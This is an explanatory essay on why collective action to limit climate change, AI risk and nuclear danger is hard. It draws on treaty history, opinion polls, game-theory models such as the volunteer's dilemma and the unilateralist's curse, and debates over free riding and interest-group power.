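The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on industrialised countries' emissions, averaging about 5 per cent below 1990 levels for 2008–2012. Developing countries had no limits. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Canada, far above its limit, announced its withdrawal in 2011. A country that missed its limit had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30 per cent penalty, but it could avoid this by refusing a limit for that period. Most countries that stayed in met their limits, some easily because their industry had collapsed after communism.

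This fits Barrett's model quite well, because Kyoto's members mostly kept their promises and the trouble came from countries that stayed out or left. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argued that Kyoto's limits were too loose, but that tightening them would achieve little unless a new treaty also enforced participation and compliance, for instance by restricting trade, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer does.

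Almost every country joined the 2015 Paris Agreement, because each one decides for itself what to pledge and faces no penalty for missing it. The agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Barrett argues in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* that enforcement is the biggest challenge for such agreements, partly because countries want to free ride and partly because even a willing country may hold back without assurance that others will act. Regular reporting can provide some of that assurance, but it does little to stop free riding.

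The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. The first withdrawal took effect in November 2020 and lasted until February 2021, when the country rejoined under Joe Biden. The second took effect in January 2026, and UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) estimated that it would cancel about 0.1°C of progress. In Barrett's model, a treaty of the minimum size collapses when a member leaves, because the others stop cutting emissions. Paris did not collapse, and around two-thirds of all countries have submitted new pledges. This may be because most countries promised roughly what they would have done for their own reasons, so they have little cause to change course when one country leaves. Governments may instead be more committed than the theory allows, but that fits the modest size of the pledges less well.

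UNEP's October 2026 report concluded that the world can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C of warming. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) compares the emissions cuts countries have pledged with those needed to keep peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C, the smallest overshoot still possible. It measures both against 2025 emissions, which were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
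|---|---|---|
| Cuts needed | 18% | 45% |
| Cuts pledged, if countries carry them out in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |

Even if countries also fulfil the pledges that depend on outside help, emissions in 2035 will be 16 billion tonnes above that path and 6 billion above a path that stays below 2°C. A second UN report, covered in Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026), put the pledged cut by 2035 at only 6 per cent. The pledges would lead to about 2.6°C of warming this century, and current policies to 2.8°C. As in the pledge-and-review experiment, targets are more ambitious than pledges, which are more ambitious than actions. Every five years of emissions at the current level add around 0.1°C to peak warming, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*.

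Barrett told State of the Planet, Columbia University's climate news site, that the effect of 25 years of negotiations was "basically very close to zero". That is hard to prove, because nobody can observe what countries would have done without the negotiations. Emissions growth slowed from 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent a year since 2016. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but it also notes that solar and wind power have spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted. Cheap clean energy can reduce emissions without a treaty. If the cost of a cut in the 100-country example fell from 3.5 to 0.9, each country would gain 0.1 by cutting even if no other country did, so none would have a reason to free ride.

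The latest UN climate conference, COP31 in Antalya, ended on 22 November 2026 without its main political agreement. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the proposed "Antalya pact", which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. The parties disagree about who was to blame. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) describes a small group that blocked any wording on fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung's *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026) blames the EU for threatening to walk out and reports that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance.

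The conference works by consensus, so either side could block a deal. Delegates agreed on 36 other items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, but they deferred the programme on cutting emissions and the guidance on national pledges. Outside the formal talks, about 80 countries signed up to a global target of getting 35 per cent of final energy from electricity by 2035. A government can sign up and still leave the work to others, as it can under the Paris Agreement, though falling solar prices give it more reason to electrify for its own benefit.

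## Why can the majority at risk not make the few stop?

Public indifference does not explain why governments put off cutting emissions. In a survey covering 125 countries, 89 per cent of people said their national government should do more to fight global warming. Most Americans also want AI to develop more slowly.

Four obstacles keep these majorities from restraining companies and governments as they would like to. One person's effort changes almost nothing, people underestimate how many others agree with them, most of those at risk cannot vote in the countries that decide, and their opponents are better organised. These obstacles need different remedies. For example, telling people how many others agree with them does not give a Kenyan a vote in an American election.

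### What majorities say they want

In September 2026 AP-NORC, an American polling centre, interviewed 2,140 adults about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast (76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans) and 8 per cent too slowly. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* puts the share at 63 per cent in February, with 16 per cent unsure. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) lists an Ipsos poll from March in which 66 per cent agreed that AI development needed to slow down.

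Which policies people support depends on the options that pollsters offer. For the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies for the most advanced AI. The institute campaigns for regulation, but according to *The AI Safety Majority*, which it also published, the questions also gave the argument against regulating.

| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
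|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

A campaigner could use this one poll to show either that voters reject a ban or that they support one. Results also vary between polls. The Future of Life Institute, another campaigning body, reports in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* that 64 per cent wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, describes a study in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But the respondents in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* wanted to slow AI development, not stop it. A majority for a ban is much less certain than the majority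 for slowing down, which looks solid because pollsters with no stake in the matter keep finding it.

Opinion on nuclear weapons is lopsided too. In a separate Pew survey from June 2025, 69 per cent of American adults said the development of nuclear weapons had made the world less safe, and 10 per cent said it had made the world safer. In 2019 the International Committee of the Red Cross surveyed 16,000 people aged 20 to 35 in 16 countries, and 84 per cent said using nuclear weapons in war was never acceptable. Neither question was about whether people wanted their own country to disarm while others kept their weapons, which is the choice governments usually say they face.

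Many people can agree on an issue without feeling strongly enough about it to change their vote. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents to the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. But these were all goals for AI policy, and respondents did not have to weigh them against prices or health care. When Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, usually only a few per cent mention climate or the environment.

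Voters who do put AI first have no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither.

### Waiting for someone else to act

The people at risk are a latent group in Olson's sense. A year of campaigning might cost someone $5,000 in time and lost income. Even if they value avoiding a disaster at $1 million, campaigning is worthwhile for them only if it lowers the chance of disaster by at least half a percentage point, which hardly anyone can do alone.

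People may hold back even when one of them could do the whole job. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a group of *n* people who each receive a benefit *b* if at least one of them volunteers. Each volunteer loses an amount *c*, which is smaller than *b*, and if nobody volunteers, everyone gets nothing. A member does best by volunteering only if nobody else does. With two members, this is a game of chicken.

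If the members cannot agree on who should volunteer, each has to leave it partly to chance. Let *p* be the probability that a given member volunteers. Volunteering is worth *b* − *c* for certain. Holding back is worth *b*, unless all the others hold back too, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. In equilibrium the two choices are worth the same, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ must equal *c*/*b*. The chance that nobody at all volunteers is therefore *c*/*b* × (1 − *p*). When the cost is a tenth of the benefit, this gives:

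| Group size | Chance that a given member volunteers | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 68% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |

Each member volunteers just often enough that the chance of nobody else volunteering stays at 10 per cent. Adding people therefore makes the group slightly less safe, because each member relies more on the others. Nobody gains from this on average, since every member expects *b* − *c*, the same as they would get by always volunteering.

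People in large groups volunteer more often than the model predicts. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) reports an experiment in which 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia each played the game once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. The benefit was €10 and the cost of volunteering was €5 or €8. With a cost of €5 and a group of about 100, the model predicts that fewer than one person in a hundred will volunteer and that about half of such groups will have no volunteer. In the experiment, 21 per cent volunteered. All 16 groups of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. Among the groups of three, a third had none when the cost was €5, and well over half had none when it was €8.

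These results are reassuring only where one volunteer is enough. An engineer who could reveal a hidden safety failure is in roughly that position, since each colleague may assume that another will speak up. A mass protest or an election campaign needs many people, and 20 volunteers in every 100 may be far too few. For most actions bystanders could take on AI, fossil fuels or nuclear weapons, Diekmann's model therefore underestimates the chance that someone will act and overestimates how much one person can achieve.

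### Underestimating everyone else

Many people will contribute if they expect others to, so mistaken beliefs about other people can keep a willing majority inactive. In the survey of 125 countries, conducted as part of the Gallup World Poll in 2021 and 2022, almost 130,000 people were asked whether they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many out of 100 people in their country would do so. Worldwide, 69 per cent said they would, but the average guess was 43 per cent. The average guess was too low in every country.

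People who tell an interviewer they would give money do seem to give more, even though their answer doesn't commit them to it. In an American sample, people who said they would give 1 per cent of their income donated 43 per cent more to a climate charity than those who said they would not.

People's own willingness was 0.46 of a point higher for each extra percentage point of willingness they saw in others. If the belief caused the willingness, closing the 26-point gap would raise the willing share by about 12 points, to 81 per cent. The real effect is probably smaller, because generous people tend to assume that others are like them, which would produce the same correlation. Correcting the belief would also help more with donations than with policy, because nearly nine in ten people already want their government to do more, and learning that they are in the majority would not give them a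 new way to make it act.

With AI, people may be resigned because of what they expect from companies rather than from their neighbours. Half of the Americans surveyed by the Future of Life Institute (2025) expected developers to build expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, although only 5 per cent wanted it built as quickly as possible. That expectation may well be right, but it can still discourage people from trying to change the outcome.

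### No vote where the decision is made

The people most willing to pay for climate action have the least say over it. In the poorest fifth of countries, 78 per cent of people would give 1 per cent of their income to climate action, compared with 62 per cent in the richest fifth. As Jones (2023) points out in *Beyond ‘Error and Terror’*, the countries most exposed to climate change are poorer ones that have contributed least to it. People in Africa cannot vote for the US Congress, although the United States produced about a quarter of all carbon dioxide emissions between 1751 and 2017 and the whole of Africa produced about 3 per cent.

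The same exclusion applies to AI and nuclear weapons. The five developers with the most computing power are all American, and Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population. Slightly more than half of all people live in countries without nuclear weapons. Many of the rest, including everyone in China and North Korea, cannot vote their leaders out of office.

Better democracy inside the deciding country would not solve this. Suppose a new technology brings Americans gains worth 60 and imposes expected losses worth 1,000, spread evenly over everyone alive. Americans bear about 40 of those losses, for a net gain of about 20, so well-informed, self-interested Americans would approve the technology in a fair referendum. Foreigners could object only through treaties, court cases or persuasion.

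Future people cannot even object. Those born in 2080 will live with warming caused by today's emissions, and their interests count only as far as present voters choose to count them. Hauser, Rand and colleagues tested how far people consider those who come later in *Cooperating with the future* (2014). In their experiment, a group of five people, called a generation, shared a pool of 100 units, and each person could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled, and there was an 80 per cent chance that another group would follow. If the group took more, all later groups got nothing.

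Most players were considerate, with 68 per cent taking 10 units or less, but the pools still collapsed. Of the 18 games that went on to a second generation, only four had a refilled pool, falling to two in the third generation and none in the fourth. If considerate players take exactly 10 units and the others take 20, one greedy player exhausts the pool. When each player has a 68 per cent chance of being considerate, all five will be considerate only about 15 per cent of the time.

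The experimenters then let each group vote. Everyone had to take the median of the five proposals, so three considerate players could overrule two greedy ones. All 20 pools survived in every generation. If the share of considerate players had stayed at 68 per cent, a group would have had a considerate majority about 81 per cent of the time, so the voting rule explains most of the improvement. The share proposing 10 units or less also rose to 88 per cent, probably because nobody had to fear that others would take more. At that share, a group has a considerate majority almost 99 per cent of the time.

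In a third version, the vote bound only three of the five players, the other two took what they liked, and many more pools collapsed. When Hauser and colleagues simulated 15 generations from the players' decisions, 84 per cent of pools survived if the vote bound everyone and 1.5 per cent if it bound only three players. This version most closely resembles the situation of real voters, who can bind companies in their own country but not those abroad. An American law could slow the five largest developers while leaving Chinese ones free.

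Future generations had no vote in any version of the experiment, yet they did well when a generous majority could bind everyone. So excluding people from a vote does less harm when the voters care about them. The experiment may exaggerate how much voters care, because its players gave up small sums they had not earned. Voters facing higher fuel bills may be less generous.

### Organised opponents

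Even a majority with a vote may lose to a smaller group that cares more. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $2 billion each and be worth $100 to each of 300 million citizens. The rule is worth three times what it costs. But each company has reason to spend up to $2 billion fighting it if that would block it, while no citizen would spend more than $100 to support it, and most would spend nothing.

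Researchers disagree about how often such opponents win. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed American policies from 1981 to 2002 with the views of different income groups and the positions of 43 interest groups. They checked whether the government adopted each policy within four years. They concluded that average citizens had "little or no independent influence", while business groups and people with incomes near the top tenth had a good deal of influence.

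Some critics replied that the income groups seldom disagree. Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016) quotes the main finding of Branham, Soroka and Wlezien in *When do the Rich Win?* that the rich and the middle class agree on more than 90 per cent of policies, and that the rich win only slightly more often when they disagree. Gilens answered a similar criticism in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* by distinguishing influence from agreement. Citizens who get what they want only because richer people want it too have no power of their own. The distinction is sound and matters most on issues where the two groups disagree.

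A newer criticism concerns the statistics. To separate the groups' influence, Gilens had looked at policies on which their support differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argued that this method can make an influential group look powerless. An invented example with six proposals shows how:

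| Proposal | Low-income support | High-income support | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer people like it more | 20% | 40% | 45% |
| | 40% | 60% | 55% |
| | 60% | 80% | 65% |
| Poorer people like it more | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| | 80% | 60% | 40% |

Within each half of the table, the chance of adoption rises by 10 points whenever support in both groups rises by 20 points. But when a single line is fitted to all six proposals, an extra point of high-income support appears to add 0.7 points to the chance of adoption, and an extra point of low-income support only 0.02. Poorer people seem to have no influence because proposals that richer people like more than poorer people do pass more often at every level of support. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and Enns found it in Gilens's data.

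The views of middle-income and high-income Americans are so similar, with a correlation of 0.94, that researchers cannot tell from the data which group politicians follow. In Enns's simulations, a group that politicians ignored completely still appeared to have influence. Enns does not claim to have shown that politicians listen to poorer people.

In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether the political conclusion had changed. In the invented example, a proposal supported by 60 per cent of richer people and 40 per cent of poorer people has a 55 per cent chance of adoption. If the two figures are swapped, the chance falls to 30 per cent. Enns doubts that a gap like this benefits the affluent. In 1986, 17 per cent of them supported a large cut to Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, compared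 with 6 per cent of low-income people. A better chance of passing did not benefit the great majority of affluent people, who opposed the cut. Enns suggests that the gap may exist because business groups, the very rich or politicians themselves are pushing such proposals.

The "affluent" in this dispute are families at the 90th income percentile, not the owners of AI companies or oil fields. These families had about $155,000 a year in 2022, which two schoolteachers in California could earn together. When Enns treated the public as one group, policy followed public opinion and business interests to a similar extent. A majority therefore has considerable influence, but business opposition can offset much of it.

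Gilens's data include only proposals that pollsters thought worth asking about. If companies kept a limit on AI or oil production from becoming a serious proposal, their success would not appear in the data.

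## Does it help that only a few actors need to agree?

Even if bystanders cannot make the few powerful actors stop, those actors might agree among themselves to stop. Bargaining is easier because there are so few of them, but this also means that any one of them can wreck an agreement, and more such actors may emerge.

David Hume made the optimistic case around 1740, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*. He argued that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow because each knows what the other wants and sees that the project will fail without him. He thought a thousand people could not agree to do it, because the plan would be too complicated to arrange and each would look for an excuse to leave the work to others.

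Oye (1985) applied similar reasoning to states in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*. Every extra party makes it harder to work out what the others want and how they will react. Nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, while 200 countries at a climate conference form 19,900. A larger group is also more likely to include a government that cares little about the future or cannot tell whether others are cheating. Punishment also becomes harder to aim at the cheater alone. If there are only two parties, one can respond to the other's cheating by cheating in return, but in a group of 20 the same response also hurts the 18 who did nothing wrong.

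Oye contrasted the Cuban missile crisis, in which two governments avoided war, with 1914, when alliances meant that retaliating against one country was retaliating against several. Having fewer governments involved may have helped in 1962, but the leaders then also knew that a war could destroy their own cities within hours.

### The smallest group that gains by acting alone

The political theorist Russell Hardin asked how many members of a group need to act. He used *k* for the smallest number who would gain by providing a good even if nobody else contributed. According to Wikisum, a site of study notes, Hardin called a group privileged if *k* is 1 and latent if *k* is larger, with intermediate groups having a *k* only just above 1.

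In the earlier example of 100 countries, *k* is 4. Those four countries don't need to persuade the other 96, but they achieve only about 4 per cent of the possible gain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they also can't punish free riders by ceasing to cooperate, because they would harm themselves.

Supporters of climate agreements among small groups of countries call the approach minilateralism. *A minilateral solution for global climate change?* (Falkner, 2015) reviews proposals for groups ranging from the United States and China alone to about 20 countries with at least three-quarters of emissions. Supporters' favourite precedent is the GATT trade agreement, which began with 23 countries, completed five rounds of talks in its first 20 years and grew into an organisation of 161 members by 2015. They also point to the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, where a few leaders,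 including those of the United States, China and India, met separately and agreed on the Copenhagen Accord after two weeks of talks among all countries had failed.

Falkner thinks these examples are weaker evidence than they seem. The leaders at Copenhagen succeeded because they avoided deciding how much each country would cut. GATT's members could expect gains from trade fairly soon and could withhold them from outsiders, whereas a country that cuts emissions pays now and shares the benefit with everyone. A club of the largest emitters therefore has the same disagreements as the full conference, and if it leaves out the reluctant ones, it covers too few emissions. The Asia-Pacific Partnership, which the United States started as an alternative to Kyoto, closed after five years with little visible effect on emissions.

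The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Are bilateral and minilateral treaties the precursors to multilateral agreements* is more hopeful, because deals between a few countries take months or years rather than decades and can use trade terms for enforcement. Its example is the free trade agreement that India and the European Union signed in January 2026. But a trade agreement benefits both sides directly, so this example fits Falkner's argument quite well.

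### Would one large country gain by acting alone?

If *k* were 1, nobody would need to negotiate. *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?* (Bilal and Känzig, 2025) tests whether this is the case for climate change. It estimates how much a tonne of carbon dioxide costs the country or region that emits it, ignoring the damage elsewhere, and compares this with the cost of avoiding emissions up to 2050.

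| | Damage to itself per tonne | Share of the economy it gains by decarbonising alone |
|---|---|---|
| United States, their estimate | $226 | 86% |
| United States, conventional method | $22 | 30% |
| European Union, their estimate | $216 | 84% |
| European Union, conventional method | $28 | 32% |

Decarbonising 23 per cent of the American or European economy would pay even without any climate damage. The conventional method measures how a country's output responds to its own temperature. Bilal and Känzig use the global average, which is more closely linked to heatwaves, droughts and storms. Their results imply that a further 2°C of warming by 2100 would leave American and European output 51 per cent lower than without that warming. That is far above most estimates, and they advise some caution because the margins of error are wide. So whether the United States is a privileged group for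 climate change, meaning that it would gain even by acting alone, depends mostly on a disputed damage estimate. Smaller economies might not gain by acting alone even if the estimate is right.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley made a similar calculation for catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. They started from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: a 10 per cent risk from AI, 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17 per cent a century, or 1.85 per cent a decade.

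They proposed that the US government spend up to $400 billion over ten years on measures such as AI safety research, early detection of new pathogens and taking missiles off high alert. They assumed that this would lower the risk over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. For Americans alone, the benefit is then:

- **Risk to each person:** a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
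- **Lives saved:** across 330 million Americans, that is an average of 181,500 lives.
- **Value in dollars:** at $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- **Value today:** if the whole benefit comes after ten years and loses 7 per cent of its value for each year of waiting, it is worth $646 billion now.

The programme is therefore worth more than it costs, even if benefits to foreigners are ignored. About 79 per cent of the benefit, or $510 billion, would go to Americans alive in 2023, so the case for the programme doesn't depend on concern for future generations either. Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction of 0.5 points more reasonable. Using that figure, and less cautious assumptions about the value of a life and the discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

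The least reliable number in the calculation is the 0.1 points, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. The programme would break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.06 points, or roughly a thirtieth of the estimated risk, which seems a modest reduction to expect from $400 billion. But if the risk were only a tenth as large, the programme would have to remove about a third of it to break even.

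The United States may therefore be a privileged group for research and defences. But it might not gain from halting AI development on its own, because developers elsewhere could carry on. Some defences are also too expensive for one country. If the same reduction in risk cost $1 trillion, it would not be worthwhile for the United States alone on these cautious figures, but it could be for several countries sharing the cost.

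### If the sum is right, why is spending so low?

Shulman and Thornley put American spending on biosecurity at about $3 billion in 2019, and spending on catastrophic AI risk at less than $100 million a year when they wrote. Their explanation is that a country can be a privileged group while its citizens are a latent one. The programme would be worth about $2,000 to each American and cost each about $1,200, but hardly anyone would gain by campaigning for it. Politicians have little reason to support it when few voters ask for it.

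The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a public lecture, adds that prevention has immediate costs, while its benefits are delayed and widely spread. Companies also earn more from powerful technology than from safeguards that also help their rivals. The lecture cites a model by the economist Charles Jones in which entirely selfish people would want to spend more than 8 per cent of GDP on reducing AI's existential risk.

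Officials may also not believe the risk estimates. Disbelief is reasonable on AI, where the estimates are most speculative, but it explains less about pandemics, since governments have already seen how much harm one can do.

### The power to block an agreement

When every party must consent, having fewer parties seems at first to help. If each party independently has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a good proposal, all of them will accept it 59 per cent of the time in a group of five and 12 per cent in a group of twenty.

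A small group of powerful actors usually can't go ahead without a reluctant member, as a large group often can. A climate agreement without China would leave out about a third of global emissions. If four of the five leading AI developers slowed down, the fifth could take the lead. Each member knows this and can demand major concessions for agreeing, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council can by threatening a veto.

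These few actors also have the most to lose from restraint. A country without nuclear weapons gives up little by supporting a ban, but no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty that prohibits them. An oil exporter loses far more than an importer if both agree to phase out oil. Limiting an agreement to the parties that matter most therefore tends to select those that are hardest to persuade.

### The unilateralist's curse

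Restraint can fail even if all of these few actors want what is best for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several actors who can each take a step that affects everybody. Each acts only if the step seems beneficial, but their judgements contain errors. If the step is in fact harmful, one overly optimistic actor is enough to cause the harm. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the value of the prize.

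Suppose each of *N* actors independently has a probability *p* of misjudging a harmful act as safe. All of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so at least one goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. When *p* is 0.1, this gives:

| Actors | Each decides alone | A majority must approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 9 | 61% | 0.09% |
| 20 | 88% | Less than 0.01% |

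Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead and temperatures fall by almost 1°C everywhere. In a real case from the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how to design a hydrogen bomb, and each kept the design secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked it out and published it because they thought secrecy was preventing public debate.

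Actors who know about the curse can correct for it by sharing their evidence, agreeing to follow a majority vote, or acting only when the expected benefit is large enough to allow for their own optimism. In 1974 American biologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until a conference at Asilomar the next year agreed on safety guidelines.

A vote among only the actors able to take a risky step could be biased towards taking it, because they may be the people who were keenest on it from the start. If only leading AI developers voted, bystanders would have no say, and neither would researchers who had stayed out of AI development because they thought the technology too dangerous.

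The percentages in the table also hold only if the actors' mistakes are independent. AI developers who rely on the same flawed safety test may all make the same mistake. The chance of harm would then stay near 10 per cent however many developers there were, and a vote would hardly lower it.

One objection is that lone dissenters have often been right historically. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. They reply that people may remember the successes better, and that excessive deference to authority may have offset the curse in the past. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes up their concession. The objection is a good reason not to require everyone's permission for everything, but it is weaker for irreversible steps, because society cannot undo the mistake after learning from it.

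Each developer decides for itself whether to publish a powerful AI model's weights, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standard for when to release advanced models openly. Tunguz, an investor, lists open-weight releases by Thinking Machines on 15 July 2026 and Moonshot a day later, and a preview of another model from Alibaba on 19 July. Open release has real benefits, and Microsoft (2026) published a letter arguing that open models widen access and competition and give Americans more control over their technology. But if one developer wrongly judges a model safe to publish, the other developers' caution won't protect anyone from it.

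Similar arithmetic applies to nuclear proliferation, although governments seek nuclear weapons for their own security rather than the common good. Oye notes that many pessimists about proliferation think deterrence becomes more likely to fail as more countries acquire weapons. The table exaggerates this danger, because the chance of a leader ordering a reckless launch should be far below 10 per cent, given the fear of retaliation. The table is a better guide to the spread of technology, where one willing supplier is enough. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea while most other suppliers refused to.

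### How long will the numbers stay small?

For nuclear weapons, it helps that only a few countries need to agree, and this could remain true for decades. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. Bomb material is hard to make, and the existing nuclear powers share an interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb, even when they cannot agree to limit their own weapons. The number could rise if American allies stopped trusting the United States to protect them, since several could build weapons fairly quickly.

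Having only a few major actors helps less with fossil fuels. It helps more among the countries that burn the fuel than among the companies that extract it, because new producers can replace the largest ones if they cut output. China, the United States and India cannot be replaced as consumers, and they will probably remain the largest emitters for decades. An agreement among the three could therefore achieve a great deal for a long time, but so far they have not wanted one that is strict enough.

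The period in which only a few actors need to agree is probably shortest for AI. In June 2026 the Chinese developer Zhipu released GLM 5.2, which came within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the price, according to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. The institute considers fear of open models excessive, but the three-month lag of the best open-weight model also suggests that followers are close. If the leaders paused and a developer three months behind kept its pace, it would catch up in three months, and the leaders would need its agreement too. Followers might slow down without new models to imitate, so the pause could last somewhat longer.

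Far fewer companies can make the most advanced chips than can train a competitive model, and new chip factories take years to build. An agreement among the governments that control the chip supply could therefore stay useful for several years, while one among today's leading developers might need new members within months.

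## Is the obstacle a failure to cooperate or a conflict of interests?

Bringing the right few governments or companies together achieves little if they don't want restraint. Some scholars think this is the usual problem. Some of them blame weak climate policy on fights inside countries, and others blame all three dangers on small groups that profit from them. The parties may also disagree about how great the danger is. Inspections, which help rivals who both want restraint but don't trust each other, would solve none of these problems.

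### Winners and losers at home

*Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Aklin and Mildenberger, 2020) argues that domestic conflict explains climate policy better than free riding does. Cutting emissions hurts some groups, such as coal miners and oil companies, and helps others, such as turbine makers. A government's policy depends much more on which side is stronger at home than on what other countries do.

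They reasoned that if free riding were the main obstacle, governments would make their own policies depend on what others did, and would do little until a treaty restrained the free riders. They found little support for either pattern in policy data, archives and interviews with officials. Governments adopted climate policies whether or not other countries did, and with or without a treaty.

Some well-known cases fit this. Finland, Norway, Sweden and Denmark introduced carbon taxes between 1990 and 1992, before any climate treaty was in force. The European Union opened its carbon market in 2005, four years after George W. Bush abandoned the Kyoto Protocol.

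The best-known evidence for the free-rider explanation is a 1997 vote in which the US Senate resolved, 95 to 0, that the country should not sign a climate treaty that exempted developing countries from limits. A senator who feared free riders would have voted this way, but so would one who only wanted to protect coal jobs, and both could have given the same reason. Aklin and Mildenberger argue that much of the evidence for free riding has this weakness, because domestic conflict would produce it too.

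Voters don't seem to insist on reciprocity either. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries and found little support for cutting fossil fuel use only if other countries did the same. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran three experiments in ten major emitting countries. Only unconditional foreign pledges raised support for climate action. If people had wanted to free ride, those pledges would have lowered their support.

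BloombergQuint's *All Politics Is Local, Including Climate Politics* presents Aklin and Mildenberger's work as a warning that negotiators can worry too much about cheating. If Aklin and Mildenberger are right, diplomats have spent decades focused on the wrong problem, and campaigners would do better to compensate coal regions and help clean industries grow until they can outvote and outspend their opponents.

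### What free-rider theory predicts

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) replied in *Comment* that standard models of free riding imply neither of the patterns Aklin and Mildenberger looked for, so the absence of those patterns is not evidence for or against free riding by countries.

Free riders need not respond to each other. In the example of 100 countries, a country loses 2.5 by cutting emissions whatever the others do, so it has no reason to make its choice depend on theirs. Making cuts conditional on other countries' cuts is one way countries might overcome free riding, and they could be free riding because none of them does this.

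Free riders may still contribute but stop too early, as in Olson's theory. Suppose avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide is worth $200 to the world, including $20 to the country that avoids it. That country will make every cut that costs less than $20 a tonne, with or without a treaty, and may pass climate laws to do so. The Nordic carbon taxes are therefore not evidence against the theory.

This reply seems logically right, but it makes free riding harder to detect, since a theory compatible with both action and inaction needs some other test. In a second article, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023), Aklin and Mildenberger maintained that evidence for free riding was still missing.

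Many free-rider models assume that each extra cut in emissions does less good than the one before, so a country should do less when others do more. In *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, Melnick (2025) compared the climate laws that 199 countries and the European Union passed between 1990 and 2024 with the number passed elsewhere the year before. Countries passed more laws after others had passed more. The strictness of their policies also rose together. On one index covering 40 countries, a one-point rise in the average elsewhere was followed by a rise of almost 0.9 points at home the next year, after allowing for each country's own trend.

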